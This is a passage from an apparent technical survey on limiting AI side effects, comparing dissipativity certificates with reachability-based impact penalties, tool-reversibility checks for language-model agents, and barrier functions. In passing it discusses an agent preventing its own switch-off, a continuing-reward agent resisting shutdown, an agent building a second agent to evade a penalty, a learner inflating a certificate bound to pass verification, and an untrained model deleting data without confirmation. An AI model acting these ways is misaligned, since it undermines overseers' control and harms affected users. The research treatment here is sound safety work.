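The long-run root-mean-square output can be as large as √56.25 = 7.5, with the angle in radians and the velocity in radians per second. A pendulum that has fallen and hangs motionless has an output of only π, or about 3.1. The gain bound alone therefore does not rule out the pendulum hanging there forever if the disturbance stays at its maximum.

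The invariance condition is much stricter. It confines the angle and velocity to a region with an area of 12.5, whereas a circle of radius 7.5 has an area of 177, so most of the practical limit comes from invariance. The gain bound also ensures that the pendulum returns close to upright once the disturbance stops, because no more supply then comes in to offset further output. Any finite γ would guarantee this. Junnarkar and colleagues fixed γ in advance and trained for a large region, so the experiment doesn't show how small γ could have been.

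For an impact limit, a designer who cares about the largest change at any moment could choose a supply rate that bounds it directly. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a theorem of this kind, which requires

S(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)S(x) + ψ(d)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1, and ψ is now a chosen function of the disturbance. The storage S loses a fraction κ of its value at each step and gains at most ψ(d). If ψ(d) never exceeds ν and S starts at or below ν/κ, then S stays at or below ν/κ.

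This works well for the neighbour's flat, where Δ_{k+1} = 0.9Δ_k + 0.1v_k describes the temperature difference that the policy makes. With S = Δ², κ = 0.1 and ψ(v) = 0.1v², the inequality holds because its right side minus its left side is 0.09(Δ − v)², which is never negative. If the wall is never more than two degrees from its baseline temperature, ψ is at most 0.4, so Δ² is at most 0.4/0.1 = 4. This is the same two-degree limit that we got earlier from forward invariance, and unlike the gain certificate's bound, it doesn't loosen over time.

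A search can also check an incremental limit, but the verifier must then cover pairs of states and pairs of actions. The tutorial does something similar for contraction, the property that two trajectories of the same system move closer together, by searching over a state and a small displacement from it. But the baseline copy adds variables to the search, and the search for the cart with the pole already took 21 hours with four variables.

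### Learning the supply rate as well

Junnarkar and colleagues decide on the supply rate before training. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train it together with the storage function. Their plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, without a disturbance, and the supply rate is

s(x, u) = xᵀQ(x)x + 2xᵀN(x)u + uᵀR(x)u

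The networks output the matrices Q, N and R at each state. Since R is positive definite, exactly one action minimizes the supply at each state, and the controller takes that action, u = −R⁻¹Nᵀx. The supply is then −xᵀΔx, where Δ = NR⁻¹Nᵀ − Q. Training also requires Δ to be positive definite, so the supply is negative away from the resting point and S must decrease there. The plant's storage function S is therefore a Lyapunov function for the closed loop.

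A continuous-time version of the heated room follows ẋ = −0.1x + u. With S = x², the storage changes at the rate −0.2x² + 2xu. For any positive r, adding ru² never lowers this rate, so s = −0.2x² + 2xu + ru² is a valid supply rate. The action with the lowest supply is u = −x/r. Setting r = 10 gives the familiar thermostat, u = −0.1x, and r = 1 gives u = −x, which acts ten times as strongly.

The dissipation inequality must hold for every state and action. It is quadratic in the action u, so Wang and colleagues can replace it with a matrix condition that depends only on the state, and the learner doesn't have to sample actions. As in the other methods, a gradient search finds counterexamples during training, and dReal makes the final check.

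They also prove that the controller is optimal, meaning it minimises a total cost over unlimited time, but the cost function comes from the learned functions. For the room it is 0.3x² + 10u² when r = 10 and 1.2x² + u² when r = 1, so each thermostat is optimal for a different cost. The training objective therefore includes a further term that pulls the learned cost towards the one the designer wants, which was |x|² + |u|² in the experiments.

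The first test was a linear electrical circuit, for which standard theory gives the optimal controller. With the extra term, the method matched the optimal cost of 19.5, and without it the cost was 34.4. A network trained only to minimise cost on simulated trajectories reached 15.0 but didn't stabilise the circuit. Its cost is below the optimum because the simulated trajectories have a limited length.

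The other tests used an inverted pendulum and the flexible rod on a cart from the 2024 experiments of Junnarkar and colleagues. The costs are averages over 30 random starting states:

| Training method | Pendulum | Pendulum, controller with memory | Rod on cart | Stability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and Lyapunov function | 119.7 | 125.7 | 3,191.2 | Yes |
| Learned supply rate | 75.2 | 42.5 | 412.9 | Yes |
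| Learned supply rate, cost matched to the designer's | 37.8 | 15.1 | 361.3 | Yes |
| Simulated trajectories only | 38.8 | 13.7 | 284.0 | No |

Learning the supply rate greatly reduced the cost compared with the usual Lyapunov method, which has no term for performance. The guarantee reduced performance slightly on the pendulum and more on the rod. The networks were very small, with a single hidden layer of 8 to 32 neurons, and the rod's certificate covers deviations of only 0.1 in each of its four state variables.

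### Who sets the limit

A learner that chooses both the storage function S and the supply rate s can satisfy the dissipation inequality without showing anything about the plant. The supply rate for the room was the rate of change of S plus ru², and the same construction works for any smooth S and any plant of this form. The stability guarantee comes from requiring Δ to be positive definite, a condition that the designer imposes and the learner can't change.

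When a dissipativity certificate is used to limit impact, the supply rate determines how much impact is allowed. Suppose the learner may choose γ in the supply rate γ²|u|² − |e|². If the environment has any finite gain, the easiest way to remove violations is to raise γ until the search finds none. The resulting certificate is true and any sound verifier will accept it, but it may allow far more change than anyone wanted. The room's two thermostats show the same problem, since each has a valid certificate with its own learned supply rate, but one heats the neighbour's wall ten times as hard as the other for the same indoor deviation.

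A fixed impact limit alone can't produce a useful controller. The supply rate γ²|u|² − |e|² contains no product of state and action, so N is zero, and the rule u = −R⁻¹Nᵀx, which picks the action with the lowest supply, gives u = 0. A designer could therefore use two supply rates, a learned one to produce the controller and a fixed one to limit its impact.

The learner can still have some freedom. Junnarkar and colleagues let training multiply the fixed supply rate by a positive number, which is harmless because dividing S by the same number gives a certificate for the original supply rate. A learned supply rate of any shape is also acceptable if the verifier proves that it never exceeds the designer's:

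s_learned(x, u) ≤ γ²|u|² − |e|² for every state and action in the set

The storage then grows by no more than the designer's supply rate allows, and the intended limit follows.

Training also shapes the certified region, and even a large region may not contain the states that matter. A limit on heat in the neighbour's flat is little use if it holds only in mild weather. The designer should specify the starting states and disturbances that the certificate must cover, and the verifier should check that S(x) ≤ ρ for each of those starting states.

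## Comparison with impact measures based on reachability

A certificate limits change only in the protected output e, which someone has to choose. Some AI safety researchers try to avoid that choice by measuring which states or goals remain within an agent's reach after it acts. By that standard, breaking a vase has a large impact because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The two best-known measures of this kind are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

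### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[δᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor δ is at most 1. If y is three steps away and δ = 0.99, then R is about 0.97. If the agent can never reach y, R is zero. If δ = 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

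One could measure impact by 1 − R(x; x̄), the difficulty of getting from the actual state x back to the baseline state x̄. But this measure hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase would pay nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all n states of the environment:

d(x; x̄) = (1/n) Σ_y max(R(x̄; y) − R(x; y), 0)

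A state y adds to the sum only if it is harder to reach from x than from x̄. Training maximises the task reward minus λ·d, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the state records whether each of several vases is whole, and the agent can otherwise move freely. With δ = 1, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, so d is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty grows with the damage, but soon very slowly. Giving more weight to the states people value, as the paper suggests, could correct this, but someone would have to decide which states those are.

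The choice of baseline also affects which side effects are penalized. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent could therefore put a vase on a conveyor belt and receive no penalty when it falls off and breaks, because by then the vase is on the belt in the baseline too and breaks there as well. To fix this, the paper simulates doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the two simulations at every later step. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in only one of the simulations, so the agent is penalized for that action.

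### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions r₁, …, r_N in addition to the task reward r. For each one, Q_i(x, u) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect under r_i if it took action u now and then pursued r_i as well as possible. The penalty compares u with the action ū of doing nothing:

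penalty(x, u) = Σ_i |Q_i(x, u) − Q_i(x, ū)|

The agent's reward becomes r − λ · penalty / scale, where the scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(x, ū).

If the designers got the task reward wrong, they will want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also be able to pursue the corrected one. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble that goal. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

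Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas this penalty also counts gains. An agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it for doing so.

Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to interpret. When an agent ends an episode by reaching its goal, it can earn no more auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale before the division, and the final penalty is λ. If the goal is worth 1, finishing is worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

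### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In each one a particular side effect was possible: pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. "Pass" means the best available outcome:

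| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
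| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the differences come from the baseline and from whether gains count. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. The later version of the relative reachability paper, which adopted the stepwise baseline, supports part of this. Both measures came close to the best possible score on three boards, averaged over 20 runs.

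That paper tested eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This requires no hidden measure, but it doesn't show that the resulting behaviour is safe.

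*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) turns the penalty into a reward for being able to do a randomly chosen task afterwards. In the formula that Naiff and Goel give, a future task of reaching state y earns

δ^max(N, N̄)

where N and N̄ are the numbers of steps to y from the actual state and from the baseline state. The slower of the two sets the reward. If a customer eats the sushi in the baseline, future tasks that need the sushi earn nothing, so an agent gains nothing by taking the sushi off the belt to save it. The 2020 paper proves that in a deterministic environment with no task reward, no policy does better than the baseline policy. It assumes that someone supplies this baseline policy and leaves the choice to later work.

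SafeLife, a harder test, is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its neighbours, so one disturbance can spread across the whole board. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before they could be applied to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then used attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward. Random rewards over the whole board would have taken far too much experience to learn, so a neural network compressed each observation into one number, which served as the reward. The network learned from random exploration, and nobody selected a reward that happened to work. This method can handle far more states than relative reachability, which in its exact form compares every pair of states.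 Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ states and therefore 10²⁰ pairs.

### Available storage as an attainable utility

Neither body of literature seems to have connected attainable utility with dissipativity, but the connection follows from the definitions in a few lines. The available storage S_a(x) is the most supply that anyone can extract starting from x. With −s as a reward, it is therefore the most total reward that an agent could collect from x if it could stop whenever it liked. In other words, it is an attainable utility, and a designer could use −s as an auxiliary reward. Let x⁺ be the next state after action u, and x̄⁺ the next state after doing nothing. If the penalty compares the values of these states, as the relative reachability paper does when it describes attainable utility, it becomes

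|S_a(x⁺) − S_a(x̄⁺)|

The agent pays for changing the available storage.

The dissipation inequality also has a meaning in these terms. Rearranged, its one-step version is

S(x) ≥ −s(u, e) + S(x⁺)

For a storage function S, the value S(x) is at least the reward from any action in state x plus the value of S in the next state. Since S is never negative, it follows by induction that no policy starting from x can collect more than S(x) in total reward, so any storage function gives a proven upper bound on an attainable utility. Turner and colleagues estimate attainable utilities by learning, whereas a certificate bounds one without learning the policy that would achieve it.

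In the example of the neighbour's flat, x is the flat's deviation from its usual temperature, u is the wall's deviation, and the supply rate for γ = 1 is u² − x². The available storage is 10x². If the policy holds the wall two degrees too warm, the flat warms by 0.2 degrees in the first hour, and the penalty for that hour is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. Over five hours the penalties add up to 8.5, before scaling and weighting. The storage is then 6.7, and the supply from the policy's actions is 20.

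The two theories don't match exactly, however:

- Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and available storage does not. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use, the value in the flat example falls from 10x² to about 8.3x². The difference is much greater for permanent changes. A deviation of one unit that lasts for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 with discounting if nobody acts again, but without discounting it is worth infinitely much. A penalty can therefore be finite where no certificate exists.
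- Available storage lets the agent stop collecting at any time. An ordinary reward has no such option, so in general the designer must add a "stop" action that earns zero from then on. For gain bounds and passivity this is unnecessary, because with an input of zero the reward −s is never negative.
- The original penalty of Turner and colleagues compares Q-values, which include the reward for the current step. In the first hour of heating it would be |0.4 − 4| = 3.6 instead of 0.4.
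- The penalty also applies when the available storage falls, while the dissipation inequality puts no limit on how fast storage may fall.

A designer who used −s as the only auxiliary reward would still have to choose e, because s depends only on the action and the protected output. Random auxiliary rewards cover far more of the environment, but no one has a proof for them.

### A lasting push and a hidden loss

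The measures disagree most clearly about a box on a floor. Let x be the box's distance from its usual place and u the distance the agent pushes it:

x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, with e = x

Suppose the agent pushes the box one metre and leaves it there. It could push the box back, so every state remains reachable, and relative reachability with δ = 1 gives no penalty. With δ = 0.99, the penalty is small. If the box can be at any of 21 positions along a line, spaced one metre apart, and the agent can push it one metre per step, moving it one metre from the middle position gives d ≈ 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

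A gain bound fails here, as it did for permanent changes in the neighbour's flat, because the squared output adds up without limit. With the supply rate |u| and the storage function S = |x|, dissipativity bounds the box's displacement by the total distance the agent has pushed it.

Whether the lasting push matters depends on where the box ends up. If the agent leaves it in front of a fire exit, being able to move it again helps little, because a reachability penalty discourages the agent from losing that option but doesn't require it to move the box. However, a gain bound would also reject a robot for tidying a room if e included the room and the room stayed tidy.

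Relative reachability can also detect damage that the certificate misses. Suppose the neighbour keeps a wax figure against the shared wall, and the figure melts if the wall is ever more than one degree too warm. The certificate for the flat's temperature still holds, with γ = 1, because e doesn't include the figure. With δ = 1, relative reachability puts the loss at 0.5, because half of all states contain an intact figure and the agent can't get back to any of them. It detects this loss only if the model of the environment includes the figure. A reachability measure therefore still depends on a list, but of state variables instead of protected variables, which is longer and depends less on anyone's judgement.

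### Penalty and proof

Relative reachability is used as a penalty in training because a constraint would be too rigid. If the agent always had to be able to restore the starting state, it could never break eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward makes breaking the eggs worthwhile, but breaking a vase can also become worthwhile if the designer sets the reward too high or λ too low. A certificate's bound holds whatever the reward, so it can rule out intended effects unless the designer leaves enough room for them when choosing γ and e.

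Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning with their penalty converges when there are finitely many states and actions. This guarantees that the agent's estimates approach fixed values, but it doesn't limit how much damage the agent may do during or after training.

Dissipativity certificates are generally easier to apply than relative reachability in continuous environments. Dissipation inequalities for temperatures and positions are often simple algebra. Relative reachability would need an integral over all states, and because an agent almost never reaches one exact temperature, it would also need a tolerance for deciding when a state counts as reached. In a discrete environment, such as one with a vase that is either whole or broken, counting states is easy and gain bounds are awkward.

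The penalties also need experience. In the gridworlds, the attainable-utility agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes while it learned the auxiliary values. The relative reachability agent began with a table in which no state was reachable from any other, and filled it in as it moved. Before such an agent has seen what happens to vases, its penalty can't distinguish breaking one from taking an ordinary step. This is harmless in a simulation, but a robot in a real house might have to break a vase before its penalty could discourage breaking one. A certificate covers the first action too if the model behind it is correct, but obtaining that model may have required disturbing the environment.

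### Offsetting and interference

An agent offsets when it undoes its own earlier effects, as the vase-rescuing agent did. In the experiments, relative reachability with an inaction baseline led to offsetting when δ was 0.99, but not when δ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty in the second case and the agent had nothing to offset.

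Lindner and colleagues judge offsetting by how it relates to the task. An agent that opens a door on its way to the shops should close it again, because opening the door was only a means to an end. But if the agent was asked to rescue a vase, it should leave the vase intact afterwards, because that was the goal. One way to protect the vase is to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that the completed state may itself have bad side effects, that many tasks have no such state, and that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to resist being switched off. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and compares its whole plan with inaction over the same window. The agent would then close the door, but would have no incentive to reverse changes from long ago that other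 people may now rely on.

Under a dissipativity limit on the total supply, offsetting uses up some of the agent's allowance. If the limit applies to the current storage S(x, x̄) instead, the agent regains allowance by returning towards the baseline. This encourages it to close the door, but also to put the vase back. Because the storage function depends only on the two states, it can't distinguish a means from an end any better than the penalties can.

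Interference means preventing changes that other people or natural processes would have made. The starting-state baseline causes it, as in the example of the agent that took the sushi off the belt. The usual certificates for controllers also favor interference, by design. A thermostat is meant to keep the weather from changing the room's temperature, and a smaller gain from weather to temperature means it does this better. If the disturbance d consisted of other people's actions, and e measured change from the starting state, a small γ would require the policy to cancel out what those people did. Measuring e − ē removes this requirement, because the same disturbance acts on the environment and on its baseline copy.

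Other people may also react to the agent, which is harder to handle. The stepwise baseline partly accounts for this by restarting from the current state, which already includes their reactions. A certificate's environment model must include these reactions, because they are effects of the policy and don't cancel.

Both impact measures also concern the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises attainable utility and the future-task method because they protect the agent's future options and not those of the people affected. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent that must not gain abilities builds a second agent that gains them instead. This doesn't get around a penalty for losing abilities. A gain bound on e covers what happens to e regardless of who causes it, so it includes the second agent's effects. But if the engineer's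 model contains no such agent, building one takes the environment outside the model, and the certificate no longer applies.

### Reversibility checks for tool-using agents

Some recent work still uses the original penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, so it needs a way to identify them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models and adjusting λ after each observed loss. Their method bounds the long-run rate of losses, but they acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

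Language-model agents that use software tools have no manageable list of states, so most of the newer methods check whether a particular call can be undone. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026), a person records, for each tool, whether another tool can reverse its effect exactly, reverse it at a loss (such as a cancellation fee), or not reverse it at all. Before the agent changes anything, the software works backwards through these records to find a sequence of calls that would undo the change. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the sequence's score. The software blocks the agent's call if the sequence scores below 0.8.

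They tested this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on the airline tasks, but fell by as much as 0.24 in the shop, possibly because customers there often request irreversible actions. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the results are better evidence of the checks' drawbacks than of their benefits.

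Other researchers train the agent itself. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, borrow an idea from compilers, which can track what each piece of code may read or write. They label each tool as computing, reading, writing or destructive, and train small models to ask the user before any destructive call. In one of their tests, an untrained model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. *RLVP* (2026) uses a penalty in training, as the original impact measures do, but it penalizes the agent for breaking stated rules, such as a rule to read data before changing it, rather than for losing options.

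In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five classes by how recoverable their calls are, with 115 in the least recoverable class. The classification is uncertain, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft when Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI. Their experiments on recovery are more informative. They let an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This restored the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. Merge software preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could likewise erase a row that someone had since added.

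A reversibility measure gives a perfect score to an agent that can return to its starting state, even if returning would destroy other people's work, which is a practical form of interference. A better measure would test whether the agent can reach the state that would have existed without it. This requires the same baseline ē as an incremental certificate.

The choice of state variables matters here too. Waghmare and Sufi regard a call as exactly reversible only if no outsider has seen or acted on the result. Kovalenko and Redchych classify sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds one message to the mailbox. If the state variables described only the mailbox, the email would count as reversible, because the agent could delete it.

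### Bounding reachable sets with storage functions

Dissipation inequalities can also answer questions about reachability. Yin, Packard and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, look for a region that contains every state a system could be in at a given time T. Their storage function V(t, x) depends on time as well as on the state, and it may be negative. Suppose the total squared disturbance up to time T is less than B. The argument then has three steps:

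1. V is at most zero for every permitted starting state.
2. Along any trajectory, V grows no faster than |d|², the squared disturbance.
3. At time T, V is therefore at most B, and the state must lie in the region where V(T, x) ≤ B.

Step 2 has to hold only in a limited set of states, as long as the proof also shows that trajectories can't leave that set before T.

Letting the storage function depend on time can make a bound tighter. For the neighbour's flat, the supply rate v²/19 with S = Δ² gave a limit of 1.03 degrees after five hours, if the total squared departure of the wall from its baseline was 20. Multiplying both by 19 gives the supply rate v² and the storage function 19Δ². If the coefficient 19 is replaced by one that changes over time, the storage function becomes S_k = p_kΔ², where p_k is 100, 55.2, 40.5, 33.4 and 29.2 after the first five hours. The inequality S_{k+1} ≤ S_k +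 v² still holds if both copies of the flat start at the same temperature. After five hours 29.2Δ² ≤ 20, so the difference is at most 0.83 degrees. No smaller limit is possible for that total. Holding the wall two degrees too warm for the five hours, which uses the same total, produces a difference of 0.82 degrees. Over longer periods the coefficient falls towards 19, so the limit for that total rises towards 1.03 degrees.

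Yin and colleagues work with systems whose equations are polynomials. Software looks for a polynomial V and tries to write the difference between the two sides of each inequality as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. One example is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂²

ẋ₂ = −x₂ − x₁²x₂ + d

The system starts anywhere in a circle of radius 1, and the total squared disturbance over one second is less than 1. The smallest ellipse around the end points of many simulated trajectories had to be enlarged by a factor of 1.37 in its equation, or about 17% in every direction, before it could be proved that no trajectory ends outside it.

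For a model of an F-18 fighter with seven state variables, the proved region after 0.4 seconds fits inside an ellipsoid with radii 1.166 times those of the smallest ellipsoid around the simulated end points. The calculation took about an hour. In seven dimensions, the larger ellipsoid has almost three times the volume of the smaller one. Some of this extra volume may be necessary, because the true reachable set may extend beyond the simulated points.

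An impact limit treats the policy's departure from the baseline action as the disturbance, and the resulting difference from the baseline trajectory as the state. The reachable region then contains every difference that any policy could cause by time T with a given total of squared departures. The bound covers a fixed period, so it can exist even when no finite gain does. For example, if the agent may push the box for K steps and its squared pushes total at most B, the box ends up at most √(KB) metres from where the baseline would leave it.

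A region of this kind may be larger than the true reachable set, so an engineer can use it to prove that a state is out of reach, but not that a state is within reach. For example, it could be used to show that no permitted action will melt the wax figure, if the state includes the wall's temperature. Relative reachability also requires knowing which states the agent can still reach. That takes either a region known to lie inside the reachable set or the reachable set itself, which Hamilton-Jacobi methods approximate on a grid.

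## Comparison with barrier, Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi methods

Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability are three established alternatives to a dissipativity certificate. Like the dissipation inequality, each turns a claim about every possible trajectory into a condition on a single step, but they prove different things.

### What each certificate proves

A Lyapunov function, which is a positive definite storage function for a supply rate of zero, proves that the closed loop returns to a set point if it falls at every step:

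S(x⁺) < S(x) for every state x except the set point

A barrier function proves that the state never enters a forbidden set. It is a function h that is negative throughout the forbidden set and satisfies

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x), with a between 0 and 1

In continuous time, the condition ḣ ≥ −a·h, where a can be any positive number, keeps h at zero or above if it starts there. The constant a sets how fast the state may approach the boundary of the safe set, where h ≥ 0. If every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents safety in this sense as the "dual" of stability.

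Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe. Here h(x) only has to measure how far x is from the forbidden set, with negative values inside it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the value V(x) as the best that any policy can do for the lowest value of h along the whole trajectory. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

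where f(x, u) is the next state after action u. If V(x) is negative, every policy starting from x eventually enters the forbidden set.

A trolley rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s², needs 2 metres to stop. When the distance to the wall, h, is 1.5 metres, V is −0.5, so a crash is unavoidable even though h is still positive. Therefore h is not a control barrier function, whereas V is one because its equation implies that some action always keeps V from falling.

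The available storage satisfies a similar equation:

S_a(x) = max{ 0, max over u of [S_a(f(x, u)) − s(u, e)] }

The Hamilton-Jacobi value function V gives the largest safe set, and the available storage S_a is the smallest storage function. Calculating either exactly means solving an optimal control problem for every state. An engineer who accepts any barrier or storage function only has to check an inequality, but may get a smaller safe set or a looser bound.

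| Certificate | What it bounds | What someone must model | Can the policy be a black box? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | Distance from a set point, which shrinks over time | Policy and environment together | No | Seconds with matrix inequalities, hours or more with a search |
| Barrier function | Where the state can go | How actions change h, and how strong they can be | Yes, behind a filter | A small calculation at every control step, but finding h is hard |
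| Hamilton-Jacobi value | Where the state can go, with the largest safe set | The whole environment | Yes, behind a filter | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Dissipation inequality | How much the output can change for a given supply | The route from actions to the protected output, or only the port for an energy tank | Yes, except in a joint proof | As for a Lyapunov function, but almost nothing for a tank |

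### Where the state goes and how much it changes

A barrier allows any amount of change inside the safe set. Suppose the designer requires the neighbour's flat to stay within one degree of its baseline temperature, so that h = 1 − Δ². The policy may then swing the flat from one degree below baseline to one degree above and back every two hours, indefinitely. Each swing requires the wall to be 19 degrees away from its own baseline temperature, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 19 = 1.

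A limit on the total supply would prevent this. If the sum of v² is limited to 20, the policy can't make even one such swing, which would use 19² = 361. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden temperatures, but the limit also doesn't specifically guard against a temperature at which something in the flat would melt.

The two approaches meet when the input is bounded. With S = 10Δ² and γ = 1, the gain certificate for the flat is

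S(x⁺) − S(x) ≤ v² − Δ²

Since Δ² is a tenth of S, this means S(x⁺) ≤ 0.9 S(x) + v², which is the earlier peak bound for the flat with both sides multiplied by ten. If the wall stays within two degrees of its baseline, the level set S ≤ 40 is forward invariant, which gives the same two-degree limit as before. The function h = 40 − S then satisfies h(x⁺) ≥ 0.9 h(x), so it is a barrier function with a = 0.1. The much looser limit of 6.3 degrees after 100 hours came from the same certificate, but that calculation dropped the output term.

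In continuous time, if no action is larger than m, a level set of the storage S is forward invariant as long as |e| is greater than γm everywhere on its boundary, because the supply is negative there and S must fall. This argument requires a tight gain bound. The bound of 100 in the 2026 pendulum experiment of Junnarkar and colleagues was too loose, and they verified invariance separately.

The argument also fails if nothing makes the storage fall. For the box on the floor, with S = |x| and s = |u|, small pushes in one direction add up and eventually carry the box across any boundary. Preventing this requires either a limit on the total push or a barrier.

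### How a safety filter changes the energy

Engineers usually apply a barrier function through a safety filter, a program that adjusts the policy's actions. When the policy proposes an action u_p, the filter solves

minimise |u − u_p|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −a·h(x)

For most mechanical systems the constraint is linear in u, so a computer can solve the filter's optimization problem hundreds of times a second. The filter needs no information about the policy except its proposed action. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) adds a control Lyapunov function to the same problem, so that the controller pursues a set point subject to the safety constraint.

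The filter's corrections also act on the environment, so an impact limit has to include them. Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, calculated the power they add. Let b_E list how fast each motor command raises the system's energy, and let b_h list how fast it raises h. Let Ψ be ḣ + a·h without the correction, which is negative exactly when the filter has to act. Provided the motors can deliver any correction, the filter's power is then

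P = −Ψ · (b_E · b_h) / |b_h|²

Since Ψ is negative, the sign of P depends on the product b_E · b_h. The filter injects energy if the commands that raise h also raise the energy. If those commands lower the energy, the filter removes energy, and a system that was stable without it remains stable.

If h subtracts a robot arm's kinetic energy from a function of its position, the filter only ever brakes the arm. One such barrier lets the arm move fast in open space but reduces the permitted kinetic energy to zero as the arm nears an obstacle. Earlier work showed that filters of this form also preserve the passivity of the original controller. If h instead adds kinetic energy, as it would for an aircraft that must not fly too slowly, the filter injects energy.

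Califano and colleagues simulated upper and lower energy limits for a mass on a frictionless spring. A barrier that capped the total energy at 10 removed any energy above that level, and one that required at least 10 added energy until the mass oscillated at that level. They then let a double pendulum with friction swing freely for ten seconds before switching on a barrier that set a minimum energy about four joules above that of hanging still. The pendulum settled into a repeating swing instead of coming to rest, as the filter kept replacing the energy lost to friction.

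The paper recommends this as a way to produce periodic movements such as walking. It is a concern for an impact limit, because a safety filter can deliver energy indefinitely. An energy tank that meters only the policy's proposed actions would miss all the energy the filter adds, so the tank has to measure the energy the motors deliver after the filter has acted.

Conversely, constraints can undo a passivity guarantee. Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* that the standard constrained controllers for robot arms are provably passive only while no constraint is active. Their alternative is a controller that enforces, in a single calculation, both passivity and a barrier that keeps the arm away from positions, such as full stretch, in which the hand can't move in some directions. Assuming unlimited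 torque, they prove that this calculation always has a solution, because the controller can also alter the reference movement that the arm is following.

The storage function measures the energy in the arm's deviation from the reference movement, so the guarantee ensures that contact stays stable. It doesn't limit how much energy the arm delivers to an object when the reference movement passes through that object.

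### Energy limits written as barriers

A barrier can also limit energy directly. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, use h = T_max − T, where T is the arm's kinetic energy and T_max is the limit. The barrier condition becomes

power into the arm from motors and gravity ≤ a·(T_max − T)

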